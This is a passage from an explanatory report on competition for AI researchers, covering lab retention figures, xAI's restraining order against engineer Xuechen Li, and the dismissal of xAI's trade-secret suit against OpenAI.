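Altman's evidence is weaker. He said on the podcast that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted, but within two weeks ten researchers were leaving for Meta. He assumed that those who refused had compared the two companies' paths and preferred OpenAI's, according to Laptop Mag's *Why OpenAI engineers are turning down $100 million from Meta*. A researcher could prefer OpenAI's path without being a missionary, by judging that OpenAI was more likely to succeed. Bosworth's explanation, that OpenAI was countering the offers, could also account for every refusal at OpenAI, but not for those at Anthropic if Amodei kept to his rule.

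Nor is a refusal always final, as Tulloch's later move to Meta showed.

The value of a refused offer also depends on what the person already owns. Anthropic was worth $61.5 billion when Amodei gave his interview, according to Fortune (2025). *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company was aiming for a stock-market listing at $2 trillion. An employee who held $5 million of its stock in 2025 would own about $163 million at that price, or somewhat less allowing for new shares issued since, and would have come out ahead financially by turning down $100 million from Meta.

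Nobody could have been sure of this in July 2025. Anthropic's shares were not publicly traded, whereas a recruit could sell Meta's as soon as they vested. Someone who cared only about money and disliked risk might well have gone to Meta. So the refusals suggest that people had faith in Anthropic, but outsiders can't tell whether they believed in its mission or expected its shares to rise.

### Counting who stays and who moves

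The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) published the best-known retention figures in May 2025, a month before Meta's raid. It used public LinkedIn profiles to see how many of each lab's recruits were still at the lab two years after joining. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* specifies that these recruits joined between 2021 and early 2023. People write their own LinkedIn profiles and do not always update them. SignalFire also had to measure Meta as a whole, because Meta's AI division has no separate LinkedIn page, and SignalFire left out xAI because it was too new.

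Zeki's analysis is more recent and covers a narrower group. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Zeki tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies, using public information compiled in August 2026. The analysis excluded managers and executives, and may have missed some people who leave little public trace.

| Lab | Recruits still there after two years (joined 2021 to early 2023) | Hires per departure in research and engineering |
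|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% (whole company) | 3 (2025) |

OpenAI's own retention record is awkward for Altman. Before Meta made any of its large offers, OpenAI was losing a third of its recruits within two years, a slightly smaller share than Meta as a whole. SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. That could support the slogan if the missionaries are at Anthropic, but SignalFire also credited flexible work, autonomy and Claude's popularity among developers.

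Anthropic's 22 hires per departure partly reflect how fast it was growing, because a lab that hires quickly will have a high ratio even if many people leave. Nolan gives average growth in research and engineering staff of about 152 percent a year at Anthropic and 97 percent at OpenAI. If both grew at those rates in 2025, Anthropic made 152 more hires than it had departures for every 100 such staff at the start of the year, which at 22 hires per departure means about 7 people left. The same calculation for OpenAI gives about 21 departures. These estimates are rough because the growth rates are averages over several years, but Anthropic does seem to have kept its people much better than OpenAI.

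DeepMind's record may be the most informative because it changed. DeepMind made about 12 hires per departure in the second quarter of 2023, but that ratio has since fallen to about 2. Of the researchers and engineers who left in the year to August 2026, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. More of them therefore went to Meta, supposedly the home of the mercenaries, than to Altman's OpenAI.

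Current and former DeepMind staff gave Nolan several reasons for the departures, including cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, low morale, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, and the appeal of stock in OpenAI and Anthropic before they went public. Some also felt that the lab's purpose had changed. DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing research and reorganised itself around Gemini. One former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". This supports part of what Altman said, since it suggests that purpose matters to researchers, but it also means that a lab can lose missionaries by changing its purpose.

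High pay did not always keep people either. Google paid more than $2 billion to bring back Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, the design behind most language models, along with part of his start-up's team. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reports that he left for OpenAI in June 2026. Two days after his move was announced, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for DeepMind's work on proteins, said he was going to Anthropic.

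### Whether the lab does better

Anthropic, the lab with the best retention, has also done very well commercially since 2025, as the slogan would lead us to expect. Its revenue was running at $47 billion a year by May 2026, and Fortune (2026) judged that it seemed to have gained an edge over OpenAI.

But people also stay at a company because it is succeeding. By Amodei's account, the staff who refused Meta had seen Anthropic's annual revenue grow from $1 billion to perhaps $4.5 billion in the half-year before his interview. OpenAI is a partial counterexample, because it lost a third of its recruits within two years even though it was still the lab that Meta was trying to catch.

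Amodei has questioned whether newer Anthropic employees are joining for the right reasons, according to a source in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The company's interviewers now ask some candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock fell to zero. One candidate said they would not be happy, and later wrote that the interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer". Future candidates can read that online, and some already pay thousands of dollars for interview coaching, so the question will probably become less useful for identifying missionaries as more people learn what to say.

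The evidence gives some support to the first half of the claim, because purpose appears to be one of several things that keep researchers at a lab. It gives much less support to the second half, and hardly any to dividing the staff of OpenAI and Meta into missionaries and mercenaries.

### Why moral language makes a pay dispute harder to settle

An ordinary pay dispute can end in a compromise. Suppose OpenAI pays a researcher $2 million a year, Meta offers $10 million, and the researcher would stay for $5 million. OpenAI can pay the $5 million or let the researcher go, and nobody has to decide who behaved badly. But once the chief executive has divided the industry into missionaries and mercenaries, asking for the $5 million looks like admitting to being a mercenary, and some people would rather leave than ask. Each raise OpenAI grants also makes the mission look less sufficient as a reason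 to stay.

A settlement between the companies is even harder. Chen's comparison with a burglary implies that Meta took something belonging to OpenAI, but OpenAI did not own its researchers and Meta had no way to give them back. Nor could the two companies agree to stop hiring from each other, because no-poach agreements raise antitrust problems. OpenAI was left with a complaint that only an admission of wrongdoing could satisfy, and Altman was in much the same position after Bosworth accused him of lying.

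Hassabis called Meta's strategy rational, so he had nothing to retract later. In the same interview, he said he tried to stay on good terms with the leaders of the other labs because they might need to cooperate, especially on safety.

The labels were awkward for OpenAI's own recruiting as well, since it later took back Verma and hired Pang from Meta.

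## What did xAI accuse the engineer Xuechen Li of, and what did the court order?

Altman and Bosworth traded accusations on a podcast and in staff meetings, where neither had to prove anything. In August 2025, xAI sued Xuechen Li, a departing engineer, in a California federal court that could take away his laptop and restrict his next job.

Xuechen Li joined xAI in February 2024 as one of its first twenty or so engineers and completed a Stanford doctorate in computer science the same year. He helped develop and train Grok. xAI sued him on 28 August 2025, a month after he resigned to join OpenAI. Li was the only defendant, and xAI sued OpenAI separately.

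### xAI's account of the summer

According to xAI's *Complaint* (2025), the company arranged for Li to sell more than $4.7 million of his shares in June and, after he asked for more cash, another $2.2 million in July. xAI alleges that on 25 July, the day he received the money from the second sale, he copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage. It says he hid this by deleting his browser history and system logs, and by renaming and compressing the files before uploading them.

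Li resigned on 28 July. xAI alleges that he had already accepted a job at OpenAI, starting on 19 August. But in its answer to xAI's other suit, OpenAI said it made the offer on 28 July and that Li accepted by 1 August, according to Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a series of articles by Sarah Tishler. If OpenAI's dates are right, Li had no formal offer on the day of the alleged copying.

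On his last day, 1 August, Li signed a certificate stating that he had searched for xAI's documents and returned them. xAI discovered the copying on 11 August, 17 days after it happened, in a routine review of logs from software meant to detect and prevent such transfers. xAI emailed Li a demand letter the same day, and alleges that he responded by changing the password on the account that held the files.

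Li hired a criminal defence lawyer and met xAI's representatives on 14 and 15 August at the Redwood City office of xAI's law firm. According to xAI, he admitted in his lawyer's presence that he had taken the files and tried to hide that he had, and he wrote out a statement by hand. He let xAI hold two laptops and a phone but not access their contents. On 18 August he signed an agreement giving forensic experts access to his devices and accounts.

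xAI says he left out the new password, and that it then found other accounts he had not disclosed. Li's lawyer replied that Li did not remember the password or the other accounts. He had changed the password only a week earlier, by xAI's account. Ten days after he signed the agreement, xAI sued.

### How strong the accusations are

The handwritten statement is very strong evidence if it contains what xAI says it does. xAI does not quote it in the complaint, but Li's lawyer was in the room, so xAI would have taken a serious risk by inventing an admission.

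xAI was much vaguer about what Li took. It described "cutting-edge AI technologies with features superior to those offered by ChatGPT" and claimed that they could save a competitor billions of dollars and years of work. Within a week the accusation was more specific. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reported that Li stood accused of stealing xAI's "entire code base". Even that would not have given OpenAI a copy of Grok, because source code is closer to a recipe than to a trained model, and a rival would still have to pay for the training.

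The complaint contains five claims: breach of Li's confidentiality agreement, breach of the certificate he signed on leaving, misappropriation of trade secrets, violation of a California law on taking computer data, and fraud. The contract claims are probably the easiest to prove, because xAI only has to show that Li kept confidential material, even if it isn't a trade secret. The trade-secret claim doesn't require proof that anyone used the files, since acquiring them improperly can be enough. xAI did not describe Li giving the files to OpenAI or anyone else.

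xAI did not ask the court to undo the stock sales. It mentions them partly to make Li look ungrateful, since it says it arranged the second one because it valued him and wanted him to stay. But anyone thinking of leaving a private company has reason to turn shares into cash first, so the sales are weak evidence that he planned a theft.

### Why Li has said so little

On 27 August, the day before xAI sued, FBI agents searched Li's home, car, hotel room and person. They seized three phones, several computers, notebooks and a flash drive, according to Li's court filings, which Beck Reed Riden describes. The authorities have told him that he is the subject of a federal criminal investigation.

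To convict Li of stealing trade secrets, prosecutors would have to prove, besides the copying and among other things, that he meant the secrets to benefit someone other than xAI and knew that xAI would suffer. If Li testified in the civil case about where the files went and who saw them, he might supply that evidence. A conviction can bring a long prison sentence, such as the 14 years a judge gave Xiaorong You in 2022 for stealing formulas for coatings, though that conviction also covered economic espionage.

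At a hearing on 2 September, Li's lawyer conceded that the court would issue a temporary restraining order, which keeps things as they are until a fuller hearing. But Bloomberg Law reports that the lawyer was worried about self-incrimination and about terms that might require access to electronics already seized. In later briefs, Li's lawyers described xAI's requests for evidence as "wide-ranging, broad-sweeping discovery" designed to help law enforcement. An innocent person under investigation could make the same arguments, so they are weak evidence about whether Li took the files.

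### The restraining order

Judge Rita Lin issued the order the same day. It was xAI's draft with her changes, so the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *[Proposed] Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) still has "Proposed" in its title.

| What Li had to do or avoid | Timing | Could he object on grounds of self-incrimination? |
|---|---|---|
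| Surrender personal devices and online accounts, with passwords, for forensic examination | Within three business days, for up to 14 days | Yes |
| Return papers, and list everywhere he had kept xAI's information | Within three business days | Yes |
| Answer written questions under oath and produce documents | Within seven days | Yes |
| Give a deposition (sworn testimony before trial) | Within ten days | Yes |
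| Not use, share or destroy xAI's information | While the order lasted | Apparently not |
| Not hold any generative-AI role at a competitor | Until xAI confirmed deletion | Apparently not |
| Not discuss generative AI with a competitor's staff, suppliers, consultants or customers | Until xAI confirmed deletion | Apparently not |

Lin softened some of the terms xAI had requested. She let Li buy new devices and open new accounts, as long as he moved nothing onto them from the old ones. She limited the search to devices and accounts he had created or used since joining xAI, and set out a way for him to protect communications with his lawyers. But she adopted xAI's proposed restrictions on his work almost word for word.

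The order is weaker evidence against Li than it might appear. Lin found that xAI's evidence met the standard for temporary relief, but Li's lawyer had already conceded that an order would follow. Beck Reed Riden treats the order as a finding that xAI would probably win on trade secrets, but the written order mentions only breaches of Li's confidentiality agreement, and Lin gave her reasons orally.

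### Silence and the ban on AI work

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from being forced to incriminate themselves. If Li listed every account where he had stored xAI's files, he would be telling prosecutors that he had the files and knew where they were. Lin therefore gave him until 3 September to say which parts of the order he refused to follow for this reason. She thought the prohibitions did not raise this problem, presumably because Li could obey them without disclosing anything.

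On 9 September she ruled that Li had to attend a deposition and respond to xAI's requests, but could invoke the privilege question by question. She also allowed xAI to seek evidence from third parties immediately.

If Li gave xAI his passwords, whatever it found might help prosecutors. If he refused, xAI could not confirm that its files were gone, and he could not work on generative AI for a competitor while the order lasted. Because the case was civil, xAI could also ask the court to draw an unfavourable conclusion from his silence. The FBI probably had some of the devices that xAI wanted to examine.

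### How the order differs from a non-compete

The restriction on Li rested on files that xAI said he had copied and still held, and it would end once xAI confirmed that they were gone. California law would have voided a contract that kept him out of OpenAI merely because he knew how Grok worked. Under the restriction, Li could still have taken a job at OpenAI unrelated to generative AI, though few such jobs there would suit someone who trains language models.

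While it lasted, the restriction was broader than many non-competes. It covered every competitor of xAI, which for a researcher like Li meant most of the obvious employers. The restriction on conversation also covered competitors' customers, so taken literally, it stopped Li from discussing generative AI with a friend who paid for ChatGPT. xAI put OpenAI's share of the chatbot market at over 80 percent.

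How long Li had to wait to start work depended partly on xAI. If he had surrendered everything by the 5 September deadline and xAI's experts had used their full 14 days before confirming the deletion, he could have started on 19 September. Without that confirmation, he would have had to wait until the order expired on the evening of 7 October, five weeks after Lin signed it.

The parties could agree to postpone the October hearing only if they also agreed to extend the order. The hearing moved to 2 December. If the parties agreed to that change, Li's wait grew to three months.

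A delay has some value to xAI even if Li never opens the files again, because what he remembers goes out of date. At the pace Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found, better methods would cut computing needs by about 10 percent in five weeks and 23 percent in three months. Li's knowledge of xAI's methods would fall behind by roughly that much if he learned nothing new in the meantime.

xAI's confidentiality agreement counts "know-how" as confidential information too, but the condition for lifting the ban only makes sense for stored material, whose deletion xAI could check.

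### The withdrawn offer

By then OpenAI had withdrawn its job offer, but the timing is uncertain. In one article, Beck Reed Riden places the withdrawal after the restraining order. In another, drawing on OpenAI's answer, it says OpenAI revoked the offer shortly after Li accepted it. So it isn't clear that Li lost the job because of the order. OpenAI may have acted once it learned of the accusations, since few companies would want to employ someone in his position while the FBI was investigating.

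The withdrawal kept Li, and any files he had, away from a rival of xAI. It also weakened xAI's suit against OpenAI, because Li never worked there and so could not have used the files for OpenAI.

### Where the case stands

Lin was to consider at the December hearing whether to replace the temporary order with a preliminary injunction, which normally lasts until trial. It is unclear whether she granted one, or whether prosecutors have charged Li.

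Lin first dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI in February 2026. According to heise online's *No plausible claim* (2026), she wrote that xAI "may state misappropriation claims against a couple of its former employees" but had no plausible claim against OpenAI. She was commenting on what xAI might be able to allege, and did not find that Li had stolen anything.

In June Lin dismissed the OpenAI suit again, without leave to amend. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* reports that she treated OpenAI's interview questions to Li as "routine". That ruling doesn't end the case against Li, which rests on his own conduct and contracts. Musk merged xAI, the company suing Li, into his rocket company SpaceX in February 2026 and renamed it SpaceXAI in July, according to KQED (2026).

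### Other former employees

The second engineer central to the OpenAI suit was Jimmy Fraiture. xAI alleges that he copied source code to a personal device on 31 July 2025, again after accepting an offer from OpenAI, but deleted it during garden leave, when a departing employee is paid but does not work. Fraiture started at OpenAI on 2 September, the day Lin restricted Li's work. xAI did not make Fraiture a defendant in that suit, perhaps partly because the alleged deletion left no files to recover.

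Musk's companies have sued at least one other engineer. In December 2025 X Corp., which runs the social network X, accused a software engineer it had fired of downloading 6 million lines of code to start a company, according to Law360's *X Corp. v. Yue et al* (2025). X belongs to xAI, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), but the case has little to do with rivalry between AI labs because it concerns a start-up and code from around the time Musk bought Twitter.

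OpenAI argues that xAI makes such accusations to frighten its staff out of leaving. That does not convincingly explain the suit against Li if he admitted in writing to taking the files. It is more plausible for some of the other former employees xAI named in its complaint against OpenAI, because OpenAI says xAI did not allege that they had taken anything.

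## Why did xAI's trade-secret suit against OpenAI fail?

xAI sued OpenAI on 24 September 2025, about four weeks after it sued Li. The suit went to the same judge, Rita Lin, who dismissed it in February 2026 and again in June. xAI had detailed allegations about what its former employees did on their way out. It had very little about what OpenAI did, and OpenAI was the only defendant.

### xAI's theory of the hiring

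Eight engineers and executives left xAI in quick succession in the summer of 2025, and nearly all went to OpenAI, according to Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi’s claims of trade secret theft* (2026). xAI alleged that OpenAI hired them as part of a scheme to get Grok's source code and xAI's methods for running data centres. (The article misdates the suit to 3 February 2026, the day of a hearing.)

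The source-code allegations centred on Li, and OpenAI quotes many of them in its motion to dismiss. xAI claimed that Li gave OpenAI an interview presentation containing confidential information on 13 July, and that OpenAI was "unsatisfied" and "strung Li along" for more than a week. On 24 July an OpenAI recruiter messaged him on Signal, an encrypted app, about a link that xAI believed led to a cloud storage location. The next day Li allegedly copied xAI's source code to a personal cloud account. Around the time of one of Li's downloads, the recruiter replied "nw!" (probably "no worries") to something Li had said, though xAI did not know what.

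xAI wanted the court to infer that the interview had not given OpenAI enough, so Li fetched the code and got a job in return. For that to work, the offer had to come after the copying. OpenAI's motion describes xAI's allegations both ways, with Li taking the code after he accepted an offer in one passage and before he received one in another. Oddly, OpenAI's own account suits xAI's story best, because it puts the offer a few days after the recruiter's first link, and so probably after the alleged copying.

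The data-centre allegations rested mainly on a finance executive who spent three months at xAI and then took a data-centre job at OpenAI. xAI claimed that he had called its data-centre operations its "secret sauce" and had sworn at the company when it asked him to sign a certificate on leaving. OpenAI replied that he had used the phrase about the data-centre team, which is not a trade secret and whose members can resign.

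### OpenAI's account

On 2 October, OpenAI filed a motion arguing that the suit should fail even if xAI had its facts right, and a separate answer disputing those facts (OpenAI, 2025). In the answer, OpenAI said the recruiter's link led to an ordinary recruiting portal with documents about pay and benefits, where Li could not upload or download anything. It included the recruiter's emails to Li. OpenAI denied asking Li for code, receiving any, or hearing from him that he had copied it. It also said the July presentation never happened.

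The emails are the best evidence in the filing because they explain the most suspicious detail in xAI's story. They also suggest that OpenAI was moving towards an offer the day before Li allegedly copied anything, which makes it less likely that he had to provide the code to get the job.

OpenAI said the finance executive left xAI because he had seen unlawful activity there, and that he had no contact with OpenAI until several weeks later. He had filed an arbitration demand against xAI, so he was not a neutral witness about his reasons for leaving. But the dates should be easy to check, and if they are right, OpenAI did not poach him.

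OpenAI also pointed out that xAI's own founders included people from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, and that OpenAI makes every recruit promise not to bring in a former employer's confidential information. Any company can easily get recruits to make such a promise, so it is weak evidence of what they do once hired.

### What xAI had to allege

None of this evidence decided the case. When a defendant moves to dismiss, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they make the claim plausible, not merely possible. The judge can disregard conclusions stated without supporting facts. xAI alleged that OpenAI "directed, instructed, financially rewarded, and/or otherwise encouraged" theft, but only "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something the plaintiff suspects but doesn't know first-hand. Lin therefore had to look at the facts xAI alleged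 in support.

The judge published a tentative view on 30 January 2026, heard arguments on 3 February and dismissed the suit on 24 February, giving xAI three weeks to amend its complaint. Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend* (2026) quotes her 15-page order: "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself."

### No acquisition or use by OpenAI

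xAI alleged only one specific occasion on which a secret reached OpenAI, Li's presentation. OpenAI would be liable only if it had reason to know that Li was revealing a secret without permission. xAI did not allege what Li showed or who at OpenAI saw it. Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California tentatively found no facts from which she could infer that OpenAI knew.

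More detailed allegations might have changed this. An interviewer who hears about a training trick often can't tell whether the other lab keeps it secret, has published it, or took it from a textbook. But Li was still working at xAI on 13 July. If xAI had been able to allege that he showed the settings of an unreleased model to engineers working on the same problem, the engineers would have had reason to wonder whether he was allowed to share them.

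### No inducement

xAI's main theory was inducement, which holds a hiring company liable because it told or encouraged a recruit to take or disclose secrets. It relied on the Signal messages, the link, the "nw!", the timing and the pay. Lin did not think these facts made it plausible that OpenAI had encouraged a theft. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026), she wrote that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI" and pointed instead to eight people who had left at around the same time.

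The timing is weak evidence against the recruiter, because people who take files to a new job will usually copy them while talking to the new employer's recruiter, whether or not the recruiter is honest. The use of an encrypted app is slightly more suggestive, but OpenAI says xAI had its own staff use personal messaging apps for work. The pay can be explained without wrongdoing, since xAI had itself offered Li and Fraiture millions of dollars.

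At the hearing, xAI's lawyers asked Lin to consider the allegations together, arguing that the "whole gestalt" was enough (Atkins, 2026, *XAI Fights Uphill To Keep Alive OpenAI IP Theft Suit*). That was a better argument than any single allegation. Several weak clues can add up to a strong case, but only if they have separate causes. Here the messages, the link, the timing and the offers all followed from OpenAI's recruiting of Li and Fraiture, which was undisputed and legal. Lin found that the facts fell short both individually and collectively.

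### No vicarious liability without use on the job

xAI could also have won without showing that OpenAI's managers did anything wrong. Under vicarious liability, an employer answers for what its employees do within the scope of their work. If a recruit puts a stolen method into the new employer's product, at least partly for the employer's benefit, the employer can be liable even if it forbade this. But the recruit has to use the secret after starting the job. Lin went through the eight people one by one.

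| Former xAI employee | What xAI alleged | Why the claim against OpenAI failed |
|---|---|---|
| Li | Copied source code and showed secrets in an interview | Li never worked at OpenAI |
| Fraiture | Copied source code and a video of Musk about a month before starting at OpenAI | No facts suggested that Fraiture used either there |
| Finance executive | Was hostile when xAI asked for a signed certificate | People have many reasons to be hostile to a former employer |
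| Two employees | Kept work chats on their own devices and shared information with an unnamed third party | The information may not have been a trade secret, and nothing tied the sharing to their work for OpenAI |
| One employee | Tried to open an xAI document about data centres after joining OpenAI | The attempt failed |
| Two employees | Left for OpenAI | xAI did not allege that they took anything |

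The employee who tried to open the document came closest to misconduct on the job. The file didn't open, presumably because xAI had cut off the employee's access. If it had opened, xAI would have had a much better claim against OpenAI.

In July 2025, Lin let such a claim go ahead in a suit by Flexport, a logistics company, against a competitor called Freightmate AI. According to OpenAI's motion, Flexport alleged that a former employee still had its secrets, that Freightmate had launched products at "incredible" speed, and that one product worked much like the allegedly stolen code. Flexport's claim went ahead without a confession or an internal email. xAI offered nothing comparable about any OpenAI product, and xAI itself said Fraiture had deleted the code before starting work.

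Fraiture's case shows why Lin was reluctant to go further. If she had inferred use from the copying and the new job alone, she would have come close to imposing liability for mere possession, which she had warned against. If a lab hired 500 people a year from competitors and 2 percent of them kept something they shouldn't, it would face ten possible lawsuits a year without doing anything wrong. It could protect itself only by searching recruits' private devices or by hiring fewer people from competitors, which would restrict researchers much as the non-competes that California forbids would.

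Lin's approach also has a drawback, because a lab that doesn't question its recruits may never learn anything that could count against it. But the lab can no longer plead ignorance once the former employer sends it details of what is missing. OpenAI says it asked xAI for such details before the suit and got no reply.

### The unfair-competition claim

xAI's remaining claim, under California's unfair-competition law, failed for a more technical reason. The state's trade-secret statute is the only civil remedy for the conduct it covers, so it displaces other state claims that depend on the same facts. This holds even when, as here, the plaintiff has not sued under that statute. Otherwise a company that could not prove misappropriation might get the same result from a vaguer law. OpenAI had made the same objection to a claim in the original complaint that it interfered with xAI's economic prospects.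 That claim does not feature in Lin's rulings.

xAI answered that the poaching itself had harmed competition. In her tentative view, Lin noted that xAI described the poaching only as a way of getting secrets and gave no other reason why it was anticompetitive. Without the secrets, xAI's grievance was that a competitor had hired its staff.

### Could xAI have found proof before discovery?

At the February hearing, xAI's lawyers argued that any proof that OpenAI had encouraged theft would be in OpenAI's own messages and files. They said they could not have that evidence before discovery, the stage at which each side can demand the other's documents and question its witnesses. Lin had already said in January that she was inclined to delay discovery until she had heard the motion to dismiss, according to Daily Journal's *Federal judge weighs staying discovery in xAI suit against OpenAI* (2026).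 xAI therefore had to allege enough facts to survive that motion without the documents it said it needed.

Lin rejected the argument even after reading the allegations in xAI's favour. At this stage, a plaintiff must allege facts that "raise a reasonable expectation that discovery will reveal evidence", a Supreme Court standard quoted in OpenAI's motion, but does not yet have to prove its case. The rule matters between competing labs because, if suspicion were enough, xAI could sue after any awkward departure and have its lawyers go through a rival's recruiting messages, and perhaps its code.

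After the dismissal, xAI asked for a six-month pause to investigate. OpenAI called the request an attempt to "bully" former employees. Lin denied it on 9 March, reasoning that xAI should have investigated sufficiently before suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).

xAI was not wholly in the dark. It knew of some of the recruiter's messages, and Lin had let it seek evidence from third parties in the case against Li since September 2025. But its information ran out where it mattered most, since it did not know what Li had said before the recruiter's "nw!", and Li could refuse to answer questions that might incriminate him.

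The objection therefore still has some merit. Under Lin's approach, a company whose recruiter asked for source code by phone would probably escape liability, because the recruiter's messages would look much the same as those of a recruiter who hadn't asked. The law allows this to spare innocent companies an expensive and intrusive search.

### The interview and the final dismissal

Lin let xAI add facts but no new claims. In March, xAI filed a new complaint that focused on Li's interview. It now alleged that OpenAI had induced Li to disclose secrets about Grok by encouraging him to discuss his work at xAI.

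On 15 June Lin dismissed this version as well. According to Bloomberg Law, she held that asking someone about past work does not amount to encouraging theft. Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) adds that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have disclosed anything confidential. Lin called it "futile" to continue and dismissed the suit "with prejudice", so xAI cannot file it again.

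The Next Web's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI* reports that Lin found xAI had described, at most, the passive receipt of information. An interviewer who hears a secret without seeking it, and without reason to recognise it as one, has not misappropriated it. Using it later, after learning where it came from, could be misappropriation.

xAI's allegations did not show that OpenAI had gone beyond ordinary interview questions and asked candidates for secrets. Almost every employer asks something like "What was the hardest problem you solved last year?" A careless candidate might reveal a secret in answering, but the question has an obvious innocent purpose. "What settings is xAI using to train its next model?" would be harder to explain innocently. The line between an ordinary question and a request for secrets falls somewhere between these two examples.

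Apple made much more specific allegations than xAI had when it sued OpenAI in the same federal district on 10 July 2026. It claims that OpenAI's chief hardware officer told Apple employees interviewing at OpenAI to bring designs and prototypes to "show and tell" sessions. OpenAI says it has no interest in other companies' trade secrets, and Apple has yet to prove its claims. But Apple was able to allege an instruction from a senior executive, the sort of fact xAI lacked, without waiting for discovery.

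### Proving use inside a trained model

Lin never had to consider whether any of xAI's secrets had gone into OpenAI's models. Sarah Tishler, writing for Beck Reed Riden, thinks this might have been an even harder problem for xAI than the one that caused its suit to fail.

With many products, outsiders can see signs that a company has used a secret. Autodesk, which makes design software, got past a motion to dismiss because a competitor's program had the same odd bugs. WeRide, a developer of driverless cars, won an injunction against a company that its former chief executive had founded. That company had demonstrated advanced driving abilities ten weeks after a key employee's last day at WeRide, and WeRide's expert testified that nobody could have developed them independently in that time. That company had also put its radar in the same unusual place on the roof as WeRide, where WeRide's code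 needed it.

Outsiders have far less to examine in a language model. Training code adjusts a very large set of numbers, and the finished model consists of those numbers without the code. If a lab used a stolen method for keeping training runs stable, its customers might notice a slightly better chatbot, or nothing at all.

Fast progress is also weak evidence of theft. If better methods keep halving the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months, they reduce it by about 18 percent in ten weeks, the interval in the WeRide case. A lab's improvement would have to be much larger than that before anyone could call it suspicious, and even then the lab might have had a good idea of its own.

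Tishler also stresses that developers do not fully understand their own models, and quotes Altman, who admitted in 2024 that OpenAI had "not solved interpretability". This is probably a smaller obstacle than it sounds, because xAI would have had to show that OpenAI's engineers put xAI's code or methods into the training process, not explain how a model arrives at its answers. Engineers leave records of what they do in code repositories, experiment logs and messages. The company holds those records, so the difficulty is mostly in reaching discovery while they still exist. Tishler therefore advises plaintiffs to demand at the outset that defendants preserve them.

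Know-how would be hard to trace even with full access. If a recruit remembers a useful setting from the old lab and types it into the new lab's code, the change will look like a routine edit in the log.

xAI would have had to identify its secrets precisely as well. An "entire code base" is a poor description of a trade secret, because any lab's code contains a lot that everyone in the field already knows.

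### Questions the rulings left open

The dismissals do not establish whether Li, Fraiture or anyone else stole trade secrets. The rules required Lin to accept xAI's factual allegations, so she assumed that the two engineers had copied source code. She did not decide whether the copied material was secret in the legal sense, whether Li's presentation took place, or whether OpenAI used anything from xAI.

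Lin ruled that xAI had not alleged enough to be allowed to look for proof. She was not weighing proof, a distinction that some of the coverage blurred. For example, Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler Quoted in Ars Technica Article About xAI v. OpenAI Lawsuit* reproduces the headline "Musk has no proof OpenAI stole xAI trade secrets, judge rules".

### The appeal and the legal fees

xAI is appealing to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, as MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported on 13 July. The appeal judges will decide for themselves whether the allegations were plausible, without deferring to Lin. They do not appear to have ruled yet.

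On the day xAI filed its notice of appeal, OpenAI asked Lin to order xAI to pay more than $1 million in legal fees. OpenAI argued that xAI had sued to discourage employees from joining a competitor rather than to protect real secrets, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI seeks $1M in fees, accuses xAI of bad-faith trade secrets suit* (2026). To win the fees, OpenAI has to show that xAI acted in bad faith, and xAI's two losses are not enough to establish that. xAI's best defence is that it had serious grounds for believing that two engineers had taken its code. It will have more trouble explaining why it also named people whom it did not accuse of taking anything.

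Even if OpenAI wins, the sum would hardly deter a company of xAI's size. Li alone received nearly seven times as much for his xAI shares in the summer he left.

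## Do disputes over staff start hostility between companies, or follow from it?

xAI and OpenAI were already enemies when OpenAI offered Xuechen Li a job, so their lawsuits are poor evidence on whether a fight over staff can turn a friend into an enemy. People and companies that were on good terms when the hiring began make a better test. Elon Musk was a friend of Google's co-founder Larry Page when he helped recruit one of Google's leading researchers. Apple was OpenAI's partner when OpenAI began hiring its hardware engineers.

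Even when a company hires from a partner before the two become hostile, the hiring may not have caused the hostility. A company often hires from a partner because it plans to enter the partner's market, and the new competition might have damaged the relationship even if nobody had changed jobs.

### Ilya Sutskever's move from Google

In 2015 Ilya Sutskever worked at Google and was already one of the best-known researchers in AI. Musk and Altman wanted him for OpenAI, the non-profit lab they were about to launch. Musk told the podcaster Lex Fridman in November 2023 that he and Hassabis, whose lab Google had bought in 2014, had competed for Sutskever, who changed his mind several times before choosing OpenAI. Musk called the hire the "linchpin" of OpenAI's success. He also said that his friendship with Page had ended over OpenAI, and that recruiting Sutskever was the key moment.

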